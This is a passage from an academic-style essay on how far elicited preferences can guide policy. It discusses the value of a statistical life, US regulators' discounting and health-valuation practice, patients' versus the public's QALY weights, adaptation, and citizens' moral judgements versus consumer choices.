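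The drivers would also be paying to remove a risk, whereas the workers demanded money to accept one. In theory, the two amounts should be nearly equal when the risk is small. Hammitt reports that in studies of health and safety, people demanded on average 5.1 times as much to accept a loss as they would pay for the equivalent gain, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary private goods. If the health and safety ratio applied to the workers, they would pay about $176 to remove the risk they accept for $900, and the value of a statistical life would fall from $9 million to under $1.8 million. Both amounts could be good forecasts, each for its own kind of choice, but choosing between them for the barriers requires a view about whether drivers are entitled to safe roads or have to buy them.

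### What income does to the number

If a worker accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $900, the implied value of a statistical life is $9 million. A worker on half the pay may need the money more and accept the same risk for $450, which implies a value of $4.5 million. These figures are useful for predicting workers' choices, but using them as policy weights would make preventing a death in a poor neighbourhood worth half as much as preventing one in a rich neighbourhood.

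A government can avoid this by using one average value for everyone, but the average isn't neutral either. Suppose a clean-air rule lowers each resident's risk by 1 in 10,000 and costs $600 per resident. At an average value of $9 million, the benefit is $900 each and the rule passes. A poor resident who would pay at most $450 for the improvement loses if she pays the $600 through higher bills, but gains if the factory's owners pay it. Whether using the average helps her therefore depends on who pays, which the average doesn't show.

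Some economists would weight each person's gains and losses by how much an extra dollar adds to that person's well-being. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that behaviour can't supply those weights without strong assumptions, because choices show how someone ranks options, not how much better one is than another. If an analyst assumes that a slightly better chance of survival adds equally to everyone's well-being, a dollar must be worth twice as much to the worker who accepts $450 as to the one who accepts $900. Weighting their dollars 2 to 1 then makes their safety count equally, which is what the analyst assumed at the start.

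Other methods rely on equally strong assumptions. One infers the weights from progressive income taxes, which assumes that legislators set the rates to maximise social welfare. Hammitt concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement.

### How US regulators use such values

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method behind the current value of preventing a death, which is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department updates it for prices and real incomes. It has therefore risen partly because Americans have become richer, but the department uses the same figure for deaths in rich and poor counties.

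Age has caused more open disagreement. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million, for use in checks on its main results. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Commission objected that the evidence came from only a few surveys, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the surveys concerned deaths from illness rather than from dangerous products. It also criticised the fact that the value halved suddenly when a person turned 18.

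These are reasonable complaints about the evidence, but they don't show that one value for all ages is a better forecast. Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks* describes values that rise and then fall with age. In its notice, the Commission attributes differences between estimates largely to income, the type of risk and the labour market, and then returns to a single value for all age groups. One of its reasons was consistency with other agencies, which is an administrative concern and not a finding about behaviour.

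The notice also describes the 2003 outcry when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave a lower value to the lives of people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution. Public anger doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. But even if older people were willing to pay less for safety, it could be wrong for a government to protect them less. Hausman observes in *Evaluating Health Consequences* that a measure that ignores wealth and other personal traits departs from how a market would satisfy people's actual preferences. He accepts this because he thinks policy should respond to public values and to what benefits or harms individuals, not extend the influence of market forces.

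In January 2026, EPA went further and stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* quotes the agency's promise to keep quantifying emissions until it trusts its models enough to monetise the effects of those emissions. EPA's stated concern was therefore how well scientists can estimate the harm from pollution, not what a life is worth. EPA said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and a spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that the agency could still consider and value health without monetising it.

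The agency treated uncertainty about costs differently. In its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, EPA (2026) estimated that the stricter limits would cost between $15.5 million and $19.4 million over eight years, depending on the discount rate, although it acknowledged that it had probably overestimated the cost per turbine and that its sample of turbines might not be representative. It estimated that by 2032 the rule would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by between 15 and 296 tons a year. Because the analysis gives costs in dollars and these cuts only in tons, a reader can't tell whether the rule is worth its cost. A wide range of dollar values for the cuts would have let readers compare them with the costs without implying false precision.

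W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". EPA denies that it values lives at zero, but a benefit without a dollar figure adds nothing to a total in dollars. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defends the older methods as peer-reviewed and long established. Researchers outside government still use them. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the cost of the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

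### Market returns and the distant future

Governments also use a discount rate to compare costs and benefits at different dates. This is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. The best-known dispute about it followed a 2006 review of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern based his rate largely on ethical argument. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments.

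Both used a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, δ is the discount for time itself, and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. When η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

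Stern argued that people should not count for less because they are born later. He set δ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which with growth of 2% gives a rate of 5.5%, close to his estimate of the return on capital. Preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

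A market return is a good summary of how people now trade earlier money for later money. But the workers on the building site bore the risk they were paid for, while most of the people whom climate change will harm in a century haven't been born. Respect for choice can't justify imposing a trade on people who took no part in it. And someone who borrows to buy a car isn't expressing an opinion about how much her great-grandchildren matter.

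Market returns don't even identify δ and η in Nordhaus's formula. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, but it fits 3.5% and 1 just as well, or 0.1% and 2.7. If growth slows to 1%, the three pairs give rates of 3.5%, 4.5% and 2.8%. Similarly, Hammitt's 2026 paper argues that a person who saves to spread her spending evenly over time may simply like steady consumption, so her behaviour doesn't show how quickly the well-being she gains from extra money declines.

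Nordhaus has a stronger argument that doesn't infer anyone's preferences from the market. If investments return 5.5%, a government that spends $249,000 to prevent $1 million of damage in a century is wasting resources. The same money would grow to about $53 million if invested for that century, so future people could repair the damage and keep the rest. This argument uses the market return as a fact about what investments yield, and its bridging premise is that governments shouldn't waste resources. It works only if someone makes the investment, leaves it alone for a century and passes the proceeds to the people harmed. If the government neither cuts emissions nor sets up the fund, those people suffer the damage and receive nothing from the fund. The argument also assumes that returns stay high and that money can make up for the damage.

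Behaviour can also raise doubts about the ethical approach. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that in a simple economy where capital returns 4% a year, Stern's parameter values imply that people should save more than 97% of their income for the future. People save far less. They might be selfish, so this doesn't refute Stern, but hardly anyone thinks such a sacrifice is a duty, which is a reason to doubt his choice of η.

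US policy has stayed closer to Nordhaus's approach. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the government's guidance on analysing regulations, uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, based on the returns on government bonds and on private capital. National Law Review reports that the 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the distant future. The lower default was still based on market data, and updates were planned every three years.

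The new guidance first applied to proposed rules in March 2024 and lasted less than a year, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A White House (2025) executive order told the budget office to reinstate the 2003 version. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, whose standard rate is 7%. For the turbine rule, the choice between 3% and 7% changed the estimated cost by about a fifth. The present value of $1 million of damage a century away is about $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%. Both rates came from market data, and officials decided how much weight to give each.

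### The case for relying on choices

The best argument for using choices is that other sources of information are worse. Edelman wants to replace revealed preferences but acknowledges their advantages. Choices contain fine detail about how each person wants to live, and they show which priorities people keep when they have to give something up. People who can't explain their values well can still choose, and purchases and votes leave records that anyone can check.

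Real stakes seem to matter. Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks* describes a survey that asked Americans how much they would pay for food with a lower risk of illness. They said they would pay only about 1.8 times as much for three times the reduction in risk, and about a quarter more to avoid a week of illness than to avoid a day of it. Someone who paid for food at these rates every week might think harder about the amounts. But in a second survey, about chronic illness, the amounts rose roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk.

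Relying on choices also limits the influence of officials' own opinions. An official who wants to correct people's preferences has to decide what those people would want with full information and perfect self-control. Fumagalli notes that critics regard the ideas of full information and perfect self-control as unavoidably normative, so the official's own view of a good life can easily influence the correction. This is a serious objection to replacing the workers' $900 with an expert's figure.

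The $900 still depends on opinion, even if it is only used to predict choices. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. She prefers the job to her other options, but she really wants better options. If many workers on the building site are in her position, the wage gap partly measures how few alternatives they have. When analysts decide whether to include such workers, they are judging which choices deserve weight.

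Choice data can still limit officials' discretion. The Consumer Product Safety Commission warns in its notice that an agency free to pick its own multiplier could make almost any regulation look worthwhile. A fixed value prevents that, and it also saves lives. If one programme prevents deaths at $90 million each and another could prevent more at $9 million each, moving $90 million from the first to the second prevents ten deaths instead of one. However, any fixed value would have these advantages, even one that a minister picked at random. To defend $9 million in particular, a regulator has to say that the workers understood the risk and that the bargain they struck shows what safety is worth to them.

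## Do the public's preferences show what is good for people?

A regulator who treats the workers' $900 as what safety is worth to them might assume that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, or only that preferences are evidence of well-being. If a weight of 0.727 is only evidence of how well people live with some pain and some trouble walking, researchers can ask whether those people live better or worse than the weight indicates.

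### Two claims about preferences and well-being

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, because people sometimes prefer things for the sake of others or because of false beliefs. A woman with kidney disease who takes a herbal remedy to heal her kidneys gets what she prefers, but if the remedy damages them she is worse off. Hausman and McPherson think welfare economics can survive without any theory of well-being. People's preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves those interests. A survey answer is therefore a reliable indicator only if respondents consider their own interests, have accurate information and reason soundly.

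Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a version of the stronger claim in which well-being consists in satisfying the preferences that people can form with accurate information and careful thought. He rejects both the version that counts every actual preference and the version that counts only the preferences of a fully informed and perfectly rational person. The woman with kidney disease is not a counterexample to his view, since she would not want the remedy if she knew what it did.

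Robert Sugden and other economists object that nobody has an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences could be uncovered. Fumagalli replies that economists don't need to find one. They can count one option as better if people never choose the other when both are available, and leave the question open where choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation. If a man would give up one year out of ten under one wording of the question and three under another, the weight implied by his answers lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Reporting a range avoids false precision, but this one may be too wide to use, since the ranking of the two drugs in the earlier example reversed when the deduction for pain fell by only about 0.06.

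Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, makes the more basic objection that satisfying a preference does not constitute well-being, however informed and rational the preference is. Someone may want a stranger she met on a train to recover from an illness, but it is hard to see how his recovery improves her life if she never hears of it. Fumagalli answers that many cases are less contested than this one, because informed preferences mostly concern people's own lives. He adds that satisfying them tends to bring people more of what matters to their welfare than satisfying ill-informed ones. This is plausible, but it supports the evidential claim at least as well, since it treats informed preferences as a good guide to something else.

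The choice between the two claims matters less to a health authority than one might expect. Both require a survey of informed preferences, which in practice must be about the respondent's own life. As Sarch (2015) points out, supporters of the evidential claim must also show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that no better evidence exists.

### Do respondents think only of themselves?

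People may consider others when they answer a time trade-off, even though the question is about their own lives and should exclude such concerns. Karimi (2015), in *A mixed methods investigation of methods of valuing health*, asked members of the public to think aloud as they valued health states. They mainly considered how a state would affect their activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and dignity, and whether they would become a burden on others.

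Fear of being a burden can lower a weight for reasons that have little to do with the patient's own good. A father who would give up only one of ten years for his own sake might give up three so that his daughter won't have to nurse him, which lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.7. A single parent might refuse to give up any years because her children need her, which raises the weight. These motives may not cancel out across a sample. They are also hard to remove, because a father may be miserable watching his daughter wear herself out, and that misery reduces his own well-being.

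### Do they know what illness is like?

How much independence matters is a value judgement, but the public can be factually wrong about how much independence people with severe arthritis have. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, tested this kind of factual knowledge. They asked 62 members of the public to rate six EQ-5D-5L states from 0 to 100 for their effect on every consequence in Karimi's list except dignity. They then used survey answers from 8,022 people in six countries, most of whom reported a diagnosed illness, to estimate how people in those states actually fare, and compared the two rankings.

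Six states form 15 pairs, so five consequences give 75 comparisons. The public's ranking differed from the patients' in eight of them. In 40 of the 75, the answer was obvious because one state was at least as bad as the other in every dimension. All eight errors were among the other 35, an error rate of 23%. Five of the eight concerned the same pair of states. The public expected moderate trouble walking to be worse than moderate trouble with usual activities for all five consequences, but the patients' answers implied the reverse. In the UK weights that the researchers list, the state with trouble walking is also rated worse, by 0.033.

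In two other cases, the public thought that a state with extreme pain and severe physical limitations would damage enjoyment and relationships more than a state with milder physical problems and severe anxiety or depression. The patients' answers again implied the reverse, but only 115 people reported extreme pain, so this estimate relies on the statistical model. The public sample was small, two-thirds of its members had degrees, and the researchers could not test for statistical significance. They describe the participants as not grossly misinformed. But if the error about walking is common, a health service that relies on the public's weights will undervalue treatments that help people work, study or run a household.

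One problem is that the descriptions consist of five short phrases, which people interpret differently. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, held focus groups with 30 British adults. One participant took "moderately" anxious to mean very anxious, and another took it to mean not that anxious. A third thought that anyone who lived with serious physical problems for ten years would become a bit depressed, although the description ruled this out. Patients also interpret the questionnaire differently. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who read "walking" as "wheeling". Two people with the same profile may therefore be in quite different states.

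### Patients' weights and the public's

If the public misjudges illness, its weights should differ from those of people who are ill. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) pooled 30 studies that compared patients' values with those of the public, health professionals or relatives. Patients gave slightly higher values. The average gap in the time trade-off was 0.05, which means they would give up about six months less out of ten years for full health. In the standard gamble it was 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance.

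The gap depended on what the patients were valuing. The time trade-off gap was 0.02 when both groups judged the same written description, but 0.24, or nearly two and a half years out of ten, when patients valued their own health. The larger figure comes from only three comparisons, and Peeters draws no firm conclusion from it.

Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, compared 72 survivors of thyroid cancer with 70 people who had never had thyroid disease. Both groups valued the same ten descriptions of treatments and complications. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the public's values were 0.044 lower than the survivors', or about five months in ten years. But Carlisle and colleagues cite another study in which the public gave higher values than patients with breast or bowel cancer.

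The gap between patients and the public also seems to depend on severity. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares how the two groups value life with Crohn's, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Their averages were close for mild disease (0.87 for patients and 0.88 for the public) but differed for severe disease (0.73 and 0.65). About 30% of patients would not shorten their lives at all to avoid severe disease, compared with 10% of the public. A general reluctance among patients to shorten life can't explain this difference, because the two groups refused about equally often when the disease was mild.

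These differences can affect funding. A cure for severe Crohn's disease that lasts ten years yields 3.5 QALYs with the public's weight and 2.7 with the patients', so each QALY costs about 30% more if the health service uses the patients' figure. Using patients' values can therefore make their own treatments harder to justify.

Mental illness may be an exception. Brazier and colleagues report some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give them lower values than the public does. They also describe a Swedish survey in which about 45,000 people valued their own health, and anxiety or depression lowered time trade-off values more than any other problem.

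Some of the gap may come from the methods. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that measurement explains most of it, and the standard gamble result partly supports them. In Peeters's alternative explanation of that result, cautious people in both groups refuse nearly any risk of death, which pushes all their values towards 1 and hides real disagreement. Surveys of people's own health also tend to miss the sickest. Only 0.1% of the Swedish sample had the worst level of mobility, and Brazier and colleagues warn that the people most affected by an illness may be the least willing to take part. Patients' averages may therefore be too high.

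### Fear, adaptation and attention

In *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture to health economists, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) argued that healthy respondents were answering the wrong question. In his view, when an interviewer asks a sighted person to value blindness, the answer measures how much she fears it, because she imagines the shock of going blind rather than an ordinary day ten years later.

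People who become paraplegic will probably adapt. Kahneman reports that within a month of their accidents, they are in a reasonably good mood more than half the time. He explains adaptation mainly by attention. Paraplegia affects their mood when they are thinking about it or when it stops them from doing something, but much less when they are laughing at a joke or enjoying a meal.

Healthy people overlook this because of what Kahneman calls the focusing illusion, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. Most Americans believe that Californians are happier than other people, because the word "California" makes them think of the climate. Kahneman and a colleague found no such difference in happiness, and Californians seldom think about their weather. A time trade-off similarly makes respondents concentrate on an illness. This distorts patients' answers too,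 because it reminds them of something they often manage to forget.

The theory also predicts that people will fail to adapt to conditions that hold their attention, such as chronic pain and depression. This fits the evidence that the public underestimates how bad depression is compared with physical problems.

A study of colostomies, in which surgeons divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, shows how hard it is to say whose view is right. Kahneman reports that current patients, former patients and healthy people had almost the same everyday mood. But former patients remembered the colostomy as terrible, and their answers to a time trade-off implied twice as large a loss of quality of life as current patients' answers did. Former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, so a lack of experience can't explain their answers. Either they misremembered it or current patients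 had lowered their standards, and we can't tell which from the trade-offs alone.

### Do people have a preference to report?

Even an informed and self-interested person can judge badly. Kahneman describes an experiment in which people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. They also held the other hand in 14°C water for a minute, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The experimenters then let them choose which trial to repeat. Up to 80% chose the longer one, even though they had just felt both and it meant more pain for them.

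Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an episode by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. This is worrying when people have to compare ten years of illness with eight years of health, because that comparison depends on duration.

Many respondents don't seem to have an answer ready. Participants in Powell and colleagues' focus groups struggled to imagine staying in the same state of health for ten years. In *Reporting and valuing one's own health*, 20 people with type 1 diabetes thought aloud as they valued their own condition, and found it hard to reduce everyday life to a single response. They considered what the assessment was for before deciding what to include.

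Some psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had. A constructed answer may depend on accidental features of the task, such as how many years it mentions or which problem it lists first. Kahneman went further and compared the utility of a health state to the ether, a substance physicists used to believe in. On this view, better surveys won't help, because there is no stable quantity to measure.

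Karimi's results are less discouraging. Participants valued six health states, discussed them in a group and valued them again. Individuals were uncertain about their preferences, but the average values did not change. This is only weak evidence that their preferences were settled, because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

A preference that respondents construct on the spot can still be good evidence about their well-being if they base it on their own priorities and true beliefs about illness. Doctors also form diagnoses on the spot, and these are reliable if they rest on the right facts and sound training. Respondents do reason about the consequences of illness, but some of their beliefs about those consequences are false.

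### Measuring experience instead

Kahneman distinguished two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the value that economists infer from people's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain that people feel, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century. Dolan (2011) recounts how economists moved away from Bentham's meaning, and cites the economist Irving Fisher, who described utility in 1918 as "wantability". Weights from time trade-offs and standard gambles measure decision utility.

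Kahneman originally proposed calculating experienced utility by multiplying the intensity of each feeling by how long it lasts and adding up the results. Five minutes of pain at level 2 would then be as bad as ten minutes at level 1. The calculation requires a scale on which level 2 is twice as bad as level 1, and ordinary ratings from 0 to 10 don't guarantee that.

A cruder measure avoids this problem. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how strong their feelings were in each. Researchers then calculate the share of time when the strongest feeling was negative. This share averaged about 18% among American women.

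In *Developing methods that really do value the ‘Q’ in the QALY*, the economist Paul Dolan (2008) proposed that health services use evidence of this kind. They would find out how happy people with various conditions are and how they judge their own lives, and ration care by these real experiences instead of the public's hypothetical preferences. He expected mental health services to gain priority. To take invented figures, suppose that treating depression reduces the unpleasant share of a 16-hour waking day from 50% to 20%, while a new knee reduces it from 22% to 18%. The first treatment spares a patient 4.8 unpleasant hours a day and the second about 40 minutes. Rationing by experience could then favour treating depression, while rationing by public preferences could favour the new knee if the public dreads immobility more than depression.

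A time trade-off about one's own health measures a preference, not experienced utility, although researchers often call its results "experience-based". As Brazier and colleagues point out, patients still have to compare their present life with a shorter one in full health. Someone who has had a lung disease for 20 years may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds lung disease. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency, which prefers weights from people who have the condition, therefore gets better-informed preferences but not a record of how patients feel.

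Economists object that people give nothing up when they rate their feelings, just as they give nothing up when they use rating scales for health, and that one person's 7 may not equal another's. The objection has some force, but people can also give something up because of a false belief, as the respondents who overestimated walking problems may have done.

Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that the evidential claim supports preferences no more than any other measure. If preferences can be evidence of well-being without a theory of what well-being is, so can reports of happiness. When the public prefers the new knee but patients' feelings favour the treatment for depression, an official who refuses to say what well-being is has no way to choose between them.

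### What contentment can hide

People can be content despite a serious loss. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles that argue for using either patients' or the public's values, and found that both sides appeal to adaptation. Some kinds of adaptation clearly improve a life. A cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up a wheelchair sport, and people become more skilful with the abilities they still have. In other cases, people merely learn to want no more than they can get.

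Critics of relying on patients often use the example of a happy slave, which appears among the arguments in *Whom should we ask?* Slavery harms a slave's interests even if he is cheerful and prefers it to freedom. The example counts against relying on his preferences as much as on his happiness, so it doesn't support using patients' time trade-offs instead of their moods.

In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) consider the most notable drawback of judging policies by happiness to be that people adapt to serious chronic illness. A government that looked only at mood might conclude that preventing paraplegia does little good. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (Adler, 2013) adds that people have preferences about more than their own states of mind. A scholar whose brain injury leaves her cheerful but unable to follow an argument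 has lost something she cared about, but a mood survey would not detect the loss.

These replies refute the view that only feelings matter, but they don't restore confidence in the public's weights, because people's fear of going blind doesn't measure what blind people miss. A rule that ignored all adaptation would be both inaccurate and insulting, since it would treat the wheelchair athlete as mistaken about her own life. To distinguish her case from the slave's, someone has to decide which changes in people's goals are improvements and which are resignation to bad circumstances.

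Kahneman came to think that well-being is more than happiness. In the lecture he said that it includes both how people feel as they live and how satisfied they are when they think about their lives. The two are only loosely correlated (about 0.4). He concluded that no single number is the utility of a health state, and that policy-makers should collect several measures and take responsibility for choosing between them.

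### When preferences change with health

Better information can't settle which state is better if illness changes what people fundamentally want. Health economists commonly assume that one state is better than another if some group, on average, prefers it. Suppose that hearing people prefer to hear and deaf people prefer to be deaf, and that each group knows exactly what the other's life is like. By the economists' standard, each group's preferences make its own state the better one. Pooling the groups only makes the result depend on how many people from each are in the sample.

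A possible solution is to compare how strongly the people in each state want to be in it, so that no life is judged by the preferences of someone who isn't living it. Suppose that, on a scale from −10 to 10 where 0 is indifference, hearing people rate hearing at 6 and deafness at −5, while deaf people rate deafness at 7 and hearing at 3. Each group prefers its own state, but by this test deafness is slightly better, because deaf people rate their own state at 7 and hearing people rate theirs at 6.

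However, the test requires a common scale for different people's attitudes, which their choices can't provide. It also raises the problem of the happy slave again, since his attitude to his condition might be a 9.

### The public value of health

Hausman's 2010 essay *Valuing health* avoids these problems by giving up preferences altogether. He distinguishes the private value of a health state from its public value. A stiff finger may end a violinist's career and hardly bother a swimmer, so its private value depends on the activities and goals each person has chosen. Public value depends on the whole range of important activities, including those a particular patient doesn't pursue. Hausman thinks health services should be concerned with people's range of choices as well as their success in what they have chosen.

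To simplify, he would describe each health state only by how it feels and how far it limits the important activities people can pursue. A state might combine mild distress with an inability to work, for example. Groups of citizens would discuss these combinations and judge which more seriously limit the goals and good lives open to the population. Researchers would then match every EQ-5D profile to a combination and give it the corresponding weight. The public would have a better reason to accept the present weights if the results resembled them, and the health service would have a case for changing them if not.

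The approach deals well with adaptation. The former cyclist may be as happy as before, but he can no longer do many activities because of his injury, so preventing such injuries is still valuable. The slave's contentment doesn't count in favour of slavery, since slavery leaves him so few good lives to choose from. Feelings are one of the two features, so the approach also gives weight to the suffering of people with depression, even if they can physically do almost anything.

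One difficulty is that the citizens in the groups may know as little about illness as survey respondents do. They would need to hear from patients, who might disagree with one another, as current and former colostomy patients do. Someone also has to decide which activities are important. A list that includes playing sport but not praying with others favours one idea of a good life. A violinist whose damaged finger has ended the only career she wants may reasonably complain if a health service gives it a low priority because most people can do without that finger.

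Another problem is that judging one limitation to be more serious than another only ranks them. Calculating QALYs also requires knowing how much more serious it is and how it compares with death. The groups would have to judge this too, perhaps by answering trade-off questions, which would bring back the earlier problems of wording and focus.

Hausman's weights would also no longer measure how well each patient's life goes. Someone might judge chronic pain a more serious limitation than deafness and still choose the pain for herself because she is a musician. Her judgement concerns what a health service ought to protect, and people who disagree can challenge it on moral grounds.

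## Can an elicited number express what people think is morally right?

The musician's judgement about what a health service ought to protect differs from her preference for her own life. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow drew a similar distinction between tastes and values. A person who ranks states of society by tastes considers only what they would consume in each, while a person who ranks them by values also applies their standards of fairness. For example, a landlord's tastes may favour lower property taxes even though his values favour higher ones that pay for schools.

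In 1955, Harsanyi used the term "ethical preferences" for the rankings people make when they force themselves to be impartial, as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he developed the idea and argued that preferences based on sadism, envy or malice should not count towards the social good.

In 1977, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A man who gives money to stop torture because the thought of it makes him ill acts from sympathy, partly for his own relief. If he would feel no worse for ignoring it but gives because he thinks torture is wrong, he acts from commitment. Commitment breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them, so a survey answer based on it is poor evidence of the respondent's well-being, though it may be good evidence of her moral views.

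Unlike tastes, moral judgements can also be disputed. Nobody needs a reason to prefer tea to coffee, but someone who says that hospitals ought to treat children first has made a claim that may be false.

### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981) that putting a price on claims about what is right is a category mistake, because it treats them as a kind of thing they aren't. He argues that people try to get what they want for themselves when they act as consumers, but support what they think is right for the community when they act as citizens. For example, he says that he speeds but wants the police to enforce the speed limit, and that he supports the Endangered Species Act although he has no use for the Colorado squawfish.

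Sagoff's best-known example is Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada where Disney planned a ski resort in the 1960s but never built it. He later described asking his students about the plan. Few had visited the valley or expected to if it stayed wild, and many would happily have gone to the resort. Yet nearly all of them thought it would be wrong to build it. An economist who added up what the students would pay to visit the resort and to visit the wild valley would probably have recommended the resort.

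Sagoff's most persuasive argument is about economists themselves. People disagree on principle about whether a safety rule should have to pass a cost-benefit test. Nobody would settle this dispute by asking economists how much they would pay to make regulations efficient. We expect economists to give reasons, and Sagoff asks why workers and environmentalists should only get to name a price.

Some of Sagoff's examples don't require two kinds of preference. One driver who switches to the bus hardly changes the traffic, but a petrol tax that moves thousands of drivers onto buses clears the road for those who keep driving. A driver can therefore drive every day and vote for the tax out of pure self-interest. The squawfish example is harder to explain this way, because Sagoff gets nothing from the fish however other people behave.

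When people value something differently as citizens than as consumers, economists can also decide in advance which valuation to use. Sugden (2005) treats cost-benefit analysis as a simulation of a market, so he would use the question that most resembles a market. This makes the analysis more consistent, but it leaves people's valuations as citizens unmeasured.

Experimental evidence suggests that people will pay for principles. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024), in *Preferences for Rights*, asked 1,800 people online to make decisions about goods for poor residents of Memphis. In one experiment, a lottery had already awarded a good to one of two similar residents, neither of whom knew the result. The experimenters would rerun the lottery unless the participant paid to keep the result. A second draw would be just as fair and would disappoint nobody, yet 53% of participants paid to prevent it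 when the good was a lawyer or health care, and 46% paid when it was a bus ticket or a gym membership.

In another experiment, participants could pay to let a resident choose between the good and cash, even if they were sure the resident would take the cash. Across the two experiments, 73% paid at least once when the good was a lawyer or health care. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, since few people think anyone has a right to keep a bus ticket won in a secret draw. The difference of about eight percentage points between the two kinds of good in the lottery is therefore better evidence of a belief in rights than the 73%.

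Caspi and colleagues point out that economists can include such concerns in welfare calculations by counting them in the participants' own utility. Sagoff rejects this approach. It turns a woman's belief that tenants are owed a lawyer into a benefit to her, so the case for the lawyer grows stronger if more people hold the belief or hold it more intensely, whether or not it is true.

Sagoff would leave such questions to politics. He cites a 1981 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that limits on cotton dust in textile mills needed no cost-benefit analysis, because Congress had already chosen to protect workers as far as was feasible. But a health service with a fixed budget can't protect every patient to that standard, so it has to decide how much one duty matters compared with another. Researchers can use the person trade-off to ask people about this without mentioning money.

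### Asking about other people

The Norwegian health economist Erik Nord has been the method's main advocate. Nord, Richardson and Macarounas-Kirchmann (1992), in *Social Evaluation of Health Care versus Personal Evaluation of Health States*, distinguish two meanings of a QALY total. It can measure how much health a programme produces, which leaves someone to consider whether the distribution is fair, or it can measure the programme's social value, in which case the number must already include fairness.

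One proposed test of whether QALYs measure social value is whether the people who supplied the weights accept the trade-offs those weights imply. If state A has a weight of 0.9 and state B 0.6, curing one person in B for a year adds 0.4 QALYs and curing one in A adds 0.1, so these people should agree that curing four people in A is as good as curing one in B. Nord and colleagues asked Norwegians and Australians to imagine being members of parliament choosing between a hospital unit that would save ten lives a year and one that would cure chronically ill patients. In all eight comparisons, the number of cures respondents required in place of the ten lives saved implied much higher weights for the illnesses than those from the EuroQol Group's early rating scale. Fewer than 30% of the people contacted replied, but the direction of the result was the same in both countries.

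Researchers disagree about the standpoint that respondents should take. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-thinking “the different perspectives that can be used when eliciting preferences in health”*, distinguish between the user of a treatment, the person who pays for it and the person who assesses its value. They think a social judgement requires an impartial assessor, such as an official deciding for the whole population. The philosopher Paul Menzel, in *How Should What Economists Call “Social Values” Be Measured?* (1999), instead thinks the questions should include the respondents' own interests, and that respondents should first learn how patients value their own condition. Menzel's approach makes people face the consequences of their principles, but it also makes their moral judgements harder to tell from their wants.

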